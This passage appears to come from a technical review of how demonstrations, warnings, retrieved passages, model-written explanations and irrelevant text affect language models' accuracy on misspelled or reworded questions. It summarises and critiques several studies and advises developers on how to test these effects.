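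*Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses damaged questions to generate instructions for correcting them. Its method, RoP, pairs damaged questions with their clean originals. GPT-4o reads some of these pairs and writes an instruction for turning the damaged version into the clean one. For scrambled letters, the instruction was to correct the spelling and improve readability while preserving the meaning and the answer choices. A model then follows this instruction to rewrite the user's query.

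In the second stage, called guidance, GPT-4o reads corrected questions with their answers and writes an instruction for solving them. The model then answers the rewritten query using this instruction. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the guidance for scrambled letters was only to solve the problem and choose the correct option.

Mu and colleagues write that they also pass the examples to the model along with the instructions, but their token counts suggest otherwise. On AQUA with scrambled letters, the average correction prompt was only 25 tokens longer than the damaged question alone, which is about the length of the instruction. The examples seem to have been used only to produce two sentences that a developer could have written by hand. RoP is therefore evidence for correcting the query in a separate step, but it provides little evidence about putting damaged examples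 into the prompt.

The main tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo and six sets of mathematics problems. With a plain prompt, the model scored 84.3 percent on clean questions. The table gives its average accuracy on five kinds of damaged question and includes a prompt with worked solutions for comparison.

| Change to the question | Plain prompt (%) | Worked solutions (%) | RoP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
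| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Neighboring words reordered | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words replaced by homophones | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

RoP gained at most 2.7 points over worked solutions on the four kinds of change to letters and words. Its largest gain was on questions with an irrelevant sentence, where the correction instruction was to remove extraneous details, which undoes that change.

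Mu and colleagues generated a separate correction instruction for each kind of damage and tested it on that same kind. In practice, developers would not know in advance which instruction a query needed. Using the wrong instruction could lower accuracy, as even the right one sometimes did. On CommonsenseQA, a method that included the instruction for irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy from 74.8 to 70.8 percent.

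They measured every drop from the plain prompt's clean score and gave no clean score for RoP, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from resistance to errors and how much from better problem-solving. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, RoP scored 82.4 percent with homophones in the questions, while the plain prompt scored 79.4 percent on clean ones. If RoP had only undone the damage from the homophones, it probably would not have exceeded the plain prompt's clean score by 3 points.

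A further experiment separates the two stages. On clean inputs, the plain prompt averaged 81.8 percent across AQUA, GSM8K and SingleEq, a set of problems that can each be solved with one equation.

| Procedure | Scrambled or wrong letters (%) | Homophones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the damaged question | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Answer it with guidance | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Correct and answer in one step | 68.7 | 69.7 |
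| Correct first, then answer | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Correct first, then answer with guidance | 77.4 | 76.6 |

Correction alone added more than 4 points for each kind of error. Guidance alone added 1.6 points for homophones and nothing for scrambled letters, although Mu and colleagues write that it also makes the model more robust by itself. When added to correction, guidance gained another 3.4 points for homophones and 0.9 for scrambled letters. The 0.9 is doubtful because the paper gives two scores for the full method on GSM8K with scrambled letters, 72.9 and 73.9 percent. If the lower score is correct, guidance added about half a point.

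Mu and colleagues do not make entirely clear which model rewrote the questions, though they mention GPT-4o as an example. If GPT-4o did, GPT-3.5-Turbo had help from a stronger model, but that does not seem essential. When GPT-3.5-Turbo took over GPT-4o's role, the average gain on scrambled letters across AQUA, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA fell only from 7.7 to 6.8 points. Most of the remaining gain came from CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose from 56.9 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on AQUA and fell by half a point on GSM8K.

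Newer models had less room to improve. Mu and colleagues tested three of them on the 254 AQUA questions. The last two columns of the table below show averages across the five kinds of damage.

| Model | Clean, plain prompt (%) | Damaged, plain prompt (%) | Damaged, RoP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74.0 | 56.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| o1-mini | 83.5 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |

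The gain shrank from 8.5 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo to between 1.4 and 3.5 on the other models. With 254 questions, differences of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. For example, o1-mini scored 4.3 points higher on questions with look-alike characters than on clean ones, though the characters are unlikely to have helped. On o3-mini, the most recent of these models, released by OpenAI in early 2025, scrambled letters lowered the score by less than a point, so there was almost no loss for RoP to reverse.

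Newer models may still need help with typos. GPT-5.4's performance dropped far more in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, who used different benchmarks and a fixed rate of errors. Correcting the errors in a separate step would be worth testing again under those conditions.

### Telling the model to expect errors

A warning is the easiest remedy in this section to apply. Two comparisons by Mu and colleagues come close to testing warnings, although they were not designed to.

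One method compared with RoP automatically generates a single instruction for answering the question. For scrambled letters on AQUA, it produced an instruction to "solve problems with scrambled or misspelled text". GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 57.9 percent both with and without this instruction. For homophones, the generated instruction mentioned "deliberate spelling errors", and the score rose from 56.3 to 59.8 percent. That is nine more right answers out of 254 questions, which could easily be chance.

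The other comparison is the one-step procedure in the table above, which went further than a warning and instructed the model to correct the errors and answer in one step. Compared with the plain prompt, this procedure lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points for scrambled letters and raised it by 0.8 points for homophones. Individual results varied widely. With homophones, accuracy rose by 5.9 points on AQUA and fell by 3.4 points on SingleEq.

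Surprisingly, the same model did better when it corrected the question in a separate step. Mu and colleagues think that restoring the text and solving the problem compete when the model has to do both in response to a single prompt. The one-step answers may also have been harder to score, for instance if the model wrote out the corrected question and put its answer in an unexpected place. Counting the unreadable answers would help to separate these explanations.

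The automatic method also shows why a developer should read a generated instruction before using it. For look-alike characters, the generated instruction was to "create math word problems", although the task was to solve them. On homophones, o1-mini scored 42.5 percent with a generated instruction and 82.3 percent with the plain prompt. A sentence about spelling seems unlikely to reduce a model's mathematical ability this much, so the cause may be answers in the wrong format.

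Another reason to expect little from warning a reasoning model about errors is that it may already detect them. GPT-5-thinking-nano usually seemed to detect typos but still lost accuracy. An instruction to ask the user about ambiguous words such as "hyptension" could be more useful.

### The same idea with rows of a table

Adversarial training has a closer counterpart in models that make predictions from tables. These models receive labeled rows as context, much as a language model receives demonstrations, and predict the label of a new row without any change to their weights. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared two ways to defend such models:

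$$\text{changing the weights:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(x+\delta\mid C,\theta),\,y\big)\right]$$

$$\text{changing the context:}\quad \min_{\delta^*}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(x+\delta\mid C+\delta^*,\theta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here h is the model, θ its weights, C the rows in the context, x the new row and y its correct label. The attacker picks the change δ that maximizes the loss 𝓛, which measures the model's error. In the first line, the defender reduces this worst-case loss by adjusting the weights. In the second, the defender keeps the weights fixed and changes the context rows by δ*, but not their labels.

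The software sets aside part of the context, attacks those rows as if they were new queries, and puts the damaged rows back with their original labels. It then repeats this with the next part, so the context already contains damaged rows during later attacks.

On a set of credit applications, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9 percent to as much as 41.2 percent, and it worked better than adversarial fine-tuning of the same kind of model. A conventional model with adversarial training reached 81.5 percent on the same data. The attacks in the test could change inputs by up to 0.5 on the study's distance scale, compared with 0.3 for those in the context, so the benefit extended somewhat beyond what the context showed.

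These accuracies count only rows from only one of the two classes, so a defense that made the model choose that class more often would also raise them, even if the model became worse at recognizing the other. The settings also differ in scale, since a tabular model can receive up to 10,000 rows as context, while most of the prompts in this section held eight demonstrations or fewer. The result shows that damaged examples can make a model more robust without changing its weights, but it gives little idea of how much a few misspelled questions would help a language model.

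### How to test it on a new model

A fair test has to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the examples themselves. The developer can add errors to a copy of the solved examples, changing nothing else, and compare both versions with a prompt that has no examples. The developer also needs to compare prompts with and without the warning, because otherwise a gain from the examples could hide a loss from the warning, or vice versa.

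Errors copied from real queries are a better choice than random letter changes because they are closer to what the model will receive from users. It also makes sense to leave some demonstrations unchanged. Zheng and Saparov got their highest scores with all eight demonstrations changed, but they also changed every query in that experiment, whereas most queries to a real application contain few errors or none.

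The test should also include clean questions and questions with other types of error, as in any trial of added context. If misspelled demonstrations help only with the misspellings they contain, they are worth keeping only when those misspellings are common. If they work no better than the clean versions, the clean ones are the better choice because they are easier to maintain and can't teach the model to write badly.

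When typos cause most of an application's errors, the two-step correction is worth trying before misspelled demonstrations. The correction step should leave numbers and names as the user typed them, and the developer should read a sample of the rewritten queries. If the user meant "hypertension" and the model silently changed "hyptension" to "hypotension", an ambiguous question would become a clear one with the wrong meaning.

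## Adding text about the subject of the question

Unlike demonstrations and warnings, supporting text gives a model information about the subject of the question. When small open models received the right passage with a misspelled question, they mostly recovered from the typos. In practice, software usually finds the passage by searching with the user's words, so typos also make the search worse. The evidence that model-written explanations help is weaker, and the most detailed study of them didn't use misspelled questions.

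### Misspelled questions with the right passage

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions: Natural Questions, which people typed into Google; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage; and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. They made five damaged versions of each question by putting wrong-key typos in 10 or 25 percent of the words.

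In the "closed-book" condition, each model saw only the question. In the "oracle" condition, it also saw the correct passages and no others, as if the search had been perfect. Typos greatly lowered accuracy in the closed-book condition. With the correct passages, accuracy mostly recovered, especially when only 10 percent of the words had typos.

This is better evidence that added context helps with typos than the studies of demonstrations provide, because in those studies the loss from typos usually stayed about the same. However, it doesn't show that the passages helped the models identify the misspelled words. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, and a correct passage often states that answer. One of the misspelled questions was "when does the cannes film festival takr place". A model with a passage about the festival can find the dates without working out what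 "takr" means. A passage that clarifies the question but doesn't contain the answer might help less.

Passages protected less against changes in wording. Making the questions vaguer lowered accuracy in both conditions, though some of the vaguer questions may have had a different correct answer. Padding the biomedical questions with redundant information also lowered accuracy substantially in both. In Llama 3.1 8B, vaguer and padded questions spread the hidden states further apart even when the passages were identical.

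The models that did best without passages weren't always the best with them. Mistral 7B's results without passages varied between the three sets of questions, but it was the most accurate of the three models when given the correct passages. A developer who plans to supply passages should therefore compare models with passages in the prompt.

### Which typos need outside information

Many typos leave only one plausible word, and the model may recognize it without help. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) gives an example of an ambiguous one. The misspelling "actuall" could be "actual" with an extra letter or "actually" with a missing one, and the model needs the surrounding text to tell which was meant. The study tests such cases separately from misspellings with a single valid correction.

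A developer can divide test questions in the same way. If a passage helps with "hyptension" but not with "hypertensoin", it is probably supplying the missing meaning. If it helps equally with both, it may just be making the question easier.

Ambiguous typos may be uncommon in ordinary text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* counted English words that become identical when their letters are scrambled, and found that they were relatively rare in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Most of them appeared in contexts that made the meaning clear. This suggests that including the surrounding sentences would often be enough to resolve an ambiguous typo. Short search queries and isolated database fields have less surrounding text.

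Definitions help in fewer cases. A glossary entry can explain an unusual term, but defining "hypertension" and "hypotension" doesn't show which condition a patient has. Looking up a misspelled word can also fail because the glossary has no entry for it.

### When the typo reaches the search engine

Most retrieval systems use the user's query both to search for passages and to prompt the model. A single typo can therefore give the model a misspelled question and the wrong passages.

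Suppose someone asks for the highest dose of "metfromin" for a patient with kidney disease. A search engine that matches words finds no passage containing "metfromin", so it ranks passages by the remaining words and may return advice about another drug. The model might have recognized metformin from the question alone, but if the prompt includes that advice, it may give the other drug's dose instead.

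A typo can also make a search engine that compares meanings retrieve the wrong passage. These search engines convert the query into a list of numbers and look for passages with similar numbers. A typo changes the query's tokens and therefore its numbers.

Perçin and colleagues measured recall, here the share of relevant passages that appeared among the first five results. The table compares BGE, which searches by meaning, with BM25, which matches words.

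| Questions | Search method | Recall without typos (%) | Typos in 10% of words (%) | Typos in 25% of words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.59 | 50.04 | 34.35 |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.87 | 25.87 | 17.12 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.82 | 62.94 | 47.75 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.81 | 54.34 | 41.92 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.06 | 30.43 | 27.83 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.22 | 35.94 | 29.87 |

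Typos in a quarter of the words cut recall on Natural Questions by about half, both for BM25, which matches words, and for BGE, which compares embeddings. Perçin and colleagues conclude that word matching withstands typos better, but this depends on the dataset. With fewer typos, BM25 lost a slightly smaller share of its recall than BGE on HotpotQA (11 percent versus 12), but a larger share on Natural Questions (28 versus 23) and BioASQ (21 versus 16).

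Some newer search models handle misspelled queries much better, but being newer doesn't guarantee this. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested models that search by meaning, including several built from large language models. They misspelled one important word in each query and measured the fall in nDCG@10, a score for the ranking of the top ten results. On MS MARCO, a set of short web searches, the older model Contriever lost about 42 percent of its score. Three general-purpose models built from language models, Qwen3, Linq and GTE, lost 6 to 12 percent. Two others, designed for searches that require reasoning, lost about 27 percent.

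Synonyms remained a problem for all of them. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the MS MARCO scores by 22 to 27 percent. Some of the replacements were poor, such as "arriving out" for "come out" in a question about an iPhone's release, so the loss would probably be smaller with natural synonyms.

Short queries seem to be more sensitive to paraphrasing because each word carries more of the meaning. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 13 to 20 percent on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but by only about 3 percent on HotpotQA, where they average almost 18. Li and colleagues suggest query length as only a partial explanation because the collections also differ in other ways.

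### How much of the damage comes from the search

A typo in a question can affect both which passages are retrieved and how the model responds to the prompt. To separate these effects, a researcher can pair the misspelled question with passages retrieved for the correct one, and the correct question with passages retrieved for the misspelled one. *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using three passages per prompt.

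The models did worst when the typo was in both the search query and the question they were given. Correcting either one improved the answers, and correcting both gave the best results. Better passages therefore recover part of the loss, but a typo in the question still makes the answers somewhat worse.

The full QE-RAG benchmark shows how large the combined loss can be. It has six sets of questions, with typing, spelling and character-recognition errors added to either 20 or 40 percent of the queries. Answers are scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the reference answer. Averaged over both models and all six sets, ordinary retrieval scored 41.84 with no errors added, 38.04 with errors in 20 percent of queries and 34.39 with errors in 40 percent.

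These averages include intact queries, so they understate the drop on damaged ones. If the answers to intact queries stayed the same, a fall of 3.80 points across all queries means a fall of about 19 points on the fifth that were damaged. The figures for 40 percent give almost the same result. The model thus lost nearly half of its usual score on damaged queries, even with three retrieved passages to work from. The errors were fairly heavy, since the program selected about three words in ten for possible damage.

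Retrieval can even make a system more sensitive. *Out of Style* (2025) varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of queries, and found that systems with retrieval were more vulnerable to these changes than models answering without it. Larger language models didn't consistently solve the problem. These results are compatible with the recovery that Perçin and colleagues observed, because their oracle condition kept the right passages in the prompt however the question changed.

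With real retrieval, their results also suggest that the search is the main weakness for typos. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, BGE and typos in 10 percent of the words, changes in the final answers had a correlation of 0.35 with changes in the search results, but only 0.06 with changes in the answers the model gave when it had the right passages. Even 0.35 is a modest correlation, so other factors caused much of the variation.

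### Protecting the search from the typo

A developer can sometimes select supporting text without searching with the user's words. This is the safest choice because a typo can't affect which text the model receives. The clinic's software, for example, can fetch the patient's latest blood pressure by record number, even if the user misspells a condition. An application that answers questions about an open document can include the paragraph the user is viewing.

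Correcting the spelling of a query before searching with it sharply lowered scores in QE-RAG, although correcting the question separately helped in the mathematics tests by Mu and colleagues. When the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected each query before the search, the average score fell from 38.04 to 26.89 with 20 percent of the queries damaged, and from 41.84 to 27.93 with none damaged.

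Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual but correct words with more common ones. This is especially likely to happen to names and technical terms, which are often the words a search depends on most. A stronger model might make fewer of these changes. A developer could also search with both the original and the corrected query and give the model both sets of results, though QE-RAG didn't test this.

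Asking the models to consider whether the query contained errors had almost no effect. With 20 percent of the queries damaged, the average score was 37.94 with this warning and 38.04 without it. A warning in the final prompt comes after the search, so it cannot change which passages the search returns.

Training the search system worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained the search model on damaged queries and fine-tuned a language model to correct queries using retrieved passages. This reduced the drop in score at 20 percent damage from 3.8 points to 2.2, without lowering the score on clean queries. Neither step changes the model that answers the question.

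These experiments used small, older models. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions without added errors. For every model, the answer with retrieved passages was at least as good as the answer without them in more than 75 percent of cases. Ordinary search results therefore usually don't harm newer models' answers, but the study doesn't show what happens when a typo makes those results worse.

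Presenting the passages as the output of a search tool, instead of placing them directly in the user's prompt, improved the results of Claude models but worsened those of GPT and Qwen models. A developer who changes models should test both arrangements again.

### Explanations written by a model

If no suitable passage exists, a model can write supporting text itself. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* compared two kinds of model-written explanations with three other kinds of added text. It measured whether the added text improved answers to unperturbed questions, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether such text makes models less sensitive to typos and synonyms.

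The researchers inserted one piece of text after one sentence of the background that came with each question, and repeated this for every sentence in turn. The five kinds were:

- **Blank:** spaces equal in length to the preceding sentence.
- **Repeat:** an exact copy of the sentence.
- **Paraphrase:** the same sentence in different words, written by GPT-5.4-Mini.
- **Self-explanation:** a sentence of additional knowledge, written by the model under test.
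- **Teacher-explanation:** the same kind of sentence, written by the stronger GPT-5.4-Mini.

The models that wrote the explanations were given the background but not the final question or the answer options, so they could not simply state the answer. The seven models tested were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The three datasets were MedQA (medical exam questions), five MMLU subjects with long questions (in history, law and medicine), and DRUID (where the task is to judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim).

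One law question shows how an explanation can mislead. A motorcyclist injures a child and tells the mother that his insurance will pay the medical bills. The question is whether a court will admit her testimony about this promise. US federal rules of evidence don't allow a promise to pay medical expenses as proof of liability. The self-explanation nevertheless makes the plausible-sounding claim that her testimony is crucial for establishing that the man admitted liability. The stronger model's explanation only describes what happens when the mother testifies, which is less informative but also less likely to mislead.

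On MedQA, the stronger model's explanations raised accuracy for six of the seven models, by 2.0 to 9.3 points. Self-explanations raised it for five, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Results were weaker on the other datasets. The stronger model's explanations added at most 1.9 points on MMLU and lowered Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on DRUID from 85.0 to 77.0 percent.

### The sign-randomisation test

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the added text contained useful information. Suppose a model has many wrong answers with margins just below zero and few right answers with margins just above it. Changing the margins in random directions would correct more answers than it made wrong. The gain would also reappear in a second run with the same inserted text, because that text would change the same answers.

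The sign-randomisation test compares the real changes with random ones of the same size. For each question and insertion point, the researchers calculated the margin m without the insertion and the change Δ that the insertion caused. They then drew a sign σ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computed a new margin:

$$\tilde m = m + \sigma\Delta$$

For example, suppose an insertion raises a margin from −0.3 to 0.2, which corrects the answer. Reversing the sign of that change would lower the margin to −0.8, and the answer would stay wrong. If another insertion lowers a margin from 0.4 to −0.2, it makes a right answer wrong. Reversing the sign of that change would raise the margin to 1.0, and the answer would stay right.

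The researchers drew random signs for all the insertion points, counted the corrected and broken answers, and repeated this 1,000 times. For each of the two counts, they found the range that contained 95 percent of the random results. An insertion passed if it corrected more answers than the top of the first range and broke no more than the top of the second. This tests whether the text moves answers toward the truth more than undirected changes of the same size would.

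The stronger model's explanations passed in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and self-explanations passed in 6. Repeats and blanks passed in 4 each, and paraphrases in 2. The next table gives the results for the stronger model's explanations on MedQA, with corrected and broken answers as percentages of all insertion points. The expected figures are averages over the random signs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Corrected (expected) | Broken (expected) | Result |
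|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.2 → 25.3 | 24.1 (12.2) | 20.0 (10.1) | failed |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9 → 54.9 | 12.4 (11.5) | 10.4 (10.4) | passed |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.7 → 55.0 | 14.1 (8.2) | 4.7 (3.5) | failed |
| Olmo 3 7B | 40.6 → 47.6 | 15.5 (10.5) | 8.5 (7.0) | failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 → 52.2 | 10.7 (8.5) | 12.1 (10.5) | failed |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.0 → 73.9 | 9.7 (5.7) | 2.8 (2.6) | passed |
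| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.4 → 76.8 | 6.3 (4.1) | 2.9 (4.2) | passed |

The two largest gains, for Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, failed the test because the explanations also turned more right answers wrong than random changes would have. The study concludes that these gains don't reflect a consistent move toward the correct answer.

That conclusion may underrate the explanations. For Gemma 3 4B, random changes would have corrected 8.2 percent of the answers and broken 3.5 percent, a net gain of 4.7 points. The real explanations produced about twice that gain. Llama 3.2 3B passed the test, but its gain of 2.0 points was only 0.9 points above what random changes would have produced. A developer who mainly wants more right answers would prefer Gemma's result, but one who must avoid breaking answers that are already right has reason to reject it.

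OLMo 2 1B is a better example of a misleading gain. Its original accuracy was close to chance, and every kind of insertion, even blank spaces, raised it by 3 to 4 points. The explanations changed about twice as many answers as expected, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which suggests that the model was mostly replacing one guess with another.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an insertion's content is useful either. If insertions had no consistent direction, about one result in 40 should exceed the upper end of the range for corrected answers, or about 0.5 passes in 21 combinations. Blanks passed four times. They may help a little by giving the model more tokens to process before it answers, which is why earlier researchers tried them. But the test also draws a separate sign for each insertion point. The background has about six or seven sentences on average, and a blank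 probably affects the same question similarly at several of these points, so treating them as independent makes the random range too narrow. Drawing one sign per question would be a stricter test.

### Where to put the text

The insertions mainly changed answers whose margins were already close to zero. Explanations moved the margins further in both directions than blanks and repeats did, so they could correct more answers but also introduce more errors.

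The effect of the added text often depended on where it was inserted. When inserting the text in at least one position corrected the answer to a MedQA question, it did so in about 55 percent of the possible positions on average. When inserting it in at least one position made a right answer wrong, it did so in 57 percent. The corresponding figures for MMLU and DRUID were between 41 and 46 percent.

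The researchers tried to predict good places to insert the text from ten features of the preceding sentence, including its length, readability, words shared with the question, and use of negation and pronouns. None of the features predicted success much better than chance. Inserting the text immediately before the question, which is common in practice, was mostly no better than inserting it elsewhere, except in some results with the stronger model's explanations.

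A developer therefore has little reason to search for the best place to add the text. Trying every position and keeping the best one would also exaggerate the benefit, unless the developer confirmed it on a separate set of questions. A fixed position, such as directly before the question, is easier to maintain and test.

### Repeating the input

Repeating the question is a useful comparison because it adds text without adding information. Repetition could still help because a language model processes text from left to right. The model processes the first words of a question without access to the rest, but when those words appear again in a second copy, it can use the whole first copy to process them. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* cites earlier work that reported improvements from repeating or rereading the input.

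In the study's own tests, repeating one sentence changed every model's accuracy on MMLU by 0.6 points or less. On MedQA, repeats and blanks gave scores within a point of each other for six of the seven models, so the repeated words seem to have mattered little. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 53.6 percent to 46.3 percent with blanks and 43.2 percent with repeats. Repeating the whole input, as most of the earlier work did, may have a different effect.

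An exact copy of the question also repeats the typo. It might help a model that could have worked out "hypertensoin" but failed to use the rest of the question. It can't show whether "hyptension" means hypertension or hypotension. A model that writes a paraphrase has to choose a meaning and may present the wrong one in correct spelling.

Generated explanations carry the same risk when the text they explain contains errors. If a model reads "hyptension" as "hypotension", its explanation will probably describe low blood pressure, which will then seem to support the misreading when the model answers the question. Generating explanations from text that the user didn't type, such as the patient's record, is safer. If a stronger model is available to write the explanations, the developer should also test whether that model gives better answers when asked the question directly.

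### Testing a system with supporting text

If the software searches for its supporting text, the developer should extend the trial described earlier by testing misspelled questions twice, once with the passages retrieved for them and once with the passages retrieved for the correctly spelled versions. If the model does much better with the second set, the search needs improving. If it does badly with both, better passages alone won't solve the problem. The developer can also check how many of the retrieved passages change because of a typo, which takes less computation because the model doesn't have to answer any questions.

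*RARE* (2025) proposes a standard for judging the answers. If a model can answer a question without retrieval, it should still answer correctly whatever passages it receives. If it can't, it should answer correctly when it has the right passage and otherwise decline to answer. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would treat a model that invents a drug's dose after a failed search the same as one that reports that the passages don't mention the drug.

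For the clinic, the blood pressure from the patient's record is the first thing to try, because it is directly relevant to the ambiguous word and a typo in the query can't change it. Retrieved guidelines are worth adding if the search also finds the right ones when the query is misspelled. Generated explanations should come last, and the developer should read a sample of them alongside the answers they changed from right to wrong.

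## When added context does nothing or does harm

Added context does nothing when it lacks the fact the model needs, or when the model would have answered correctly anyway. Comparing answers with and without the context will usually reveal both cases.

Harm is harder to diagnose because different problems can cause the same loss of accuracy. The added text may be irrelevant, too long, or tampered with, or it may look like an answer to the question without being one. Each problem produces a different pattern in test results and needs a different fix.

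### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Software often adds more text than a question needs. The clinic's program might include a patient's whole record when only one blood pressure reading matters. Shi and colleagues (2023), as cited by Zhang and colleagues, showed that irrelevant information could substantially lower accuracy in arithmetic reasoning. Newer models look much steadier on average, but some individual answers still change a great deal.

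Zhang and colleagues designed two of the measures described earlier, instability and worst-tail degradation, for an experiment on this problem. They invented words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm", and joined them into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. The model received one of these texts as a separate message before the question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting.

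Each figure in the table is a model's most extreme result across the four benchmarks, in percentage points, so the figures in one row can come from different benchmarks. The last two columns exclude the estimated sampling noise.

| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
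| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

The invented words barely changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but the average can hide large changes on individual questions. In the most degraded tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-5.4's chance of a right answer fell by 26.2 points on average. Because these are only a tenth of the questions, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only about 2.6 points. Most questions hardly changed, and the most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3 percent of the total change.

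Mistral Large 3 had the largest loss, 53.2 points on GPQA. This is an average over the worst tenth of questions, which is only 19 of the 190 that Zhang and colleagues used from that benchmark. Before they subtracted the noise, the loss was 65.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 49.1 to 79.1. Its exact size is uncertain, but it is far too large to be due to chance. Mistral Large 3 also lost about 50 points in the worst tenth on two of the other three benchmarks.

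These changes can be odd, as in two of GPT-5.4's answers. Asked to compute 22/2 + 9, the model gave the correct answer, 20, without the invented words and 19 with them. Asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical line of symmetry, it chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the invented words and the correct answer, E, with them.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify GPT-5.4's errors on the questions where its results changed most. On MMLU-Pro, 62 percent of the errors that appeared with the invented words were calculation mistakes. The errors that disappeared were more varied, and in about a fifth of them GPT-5.4 had solved a different problem from the one asked. On SimpleQA, nearly all the changes involved wrong facts. These labels come from a language model, so they are a rough guide.

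Invented words are unlikely to appear in a real prompt, but more natural text had similar effects. The researchers also tried random tokens, random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The conversation caused the most instability. It closely resembles a set of demonstrations, except that the model supplied the answers and some were presumably wrong. Demonstrations may therefore change some answers simply by being in the prompt, in addition to any effect of what the model learns from them.

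In a trial, this failure appears as some answers changing from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, while average accuracy hardly moves. Meaningless text can also raise accuracy, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on GPQA rose from 57.2 to 65.7 percent with the invented words. A developer who saw a similar gain after giving this model a retrieved passage might credit the passage, although meaningless text could have had the same effect. The filler prompt recommended for the four-way trial guards against this mistake. If the filler changes as many answers as the real context and raises accuracy as much, the content has probably contributed nothing.

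### Predicting which answers will change

Software could leave out the extra text for questions at risk if it could identify them in advance. Zhang and colleagues found little basis for predicting which questions these are. The size and direction of the change on each MMLU-Pro question had an average correlation of zero between models. When they compared the 50 most degraded questions for two models, about eight appeared on both lists, while chance would give about five.

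Noise doesn't explain these changes. When the researchers split a model's answers into two halves and computed the changes separately, the results correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, so each model has its own fairly stable set of questions whose answers change easily. Which questions these are depends only partly on the added text. For GPT-5.4, changes caused by different kinds of irrelevant text correlated at 0.37 on average on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

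Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. Three models judged whether each question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and their judgments were unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. The model's own uncertainty was a slightly better predictor, since accuracy tended to change more on questions it answered correctly only some of the time. The correlation was 0.21, though noise in the estimates would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

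This agrees with the earlier account of margins, since added text that favors no particular answer more easily changes an answer that starts near the decision boundary. A developer can test for this by asking a question several times without added context. If the answers disagree, added text is more likely to change the result, and a person may need to check it. But the correlation is weak, so added text may still change the result even when the answers agree.

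Results from one model are almost no help in predicting which questions will be fragile for another, and a new version of the same model may be just as different. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of small open models from before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With Google's Gemma 4 12B, the changes in the two versions had a correlation of about 0.01. The later version was much more accurate on MMLU (78.5 percent against 58.5), but its worst-tail degradation was higher, at 40.7 points against 24.5. Qwen3.5-9B's worst-tail degradation rose less, from 13.7 points to 21.3. An upgrade that raises accuracy can therefore make the software more sensitive to clutter in the prompt, so developers should repeat the trial after every upgrade.

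### How much reasoning helps

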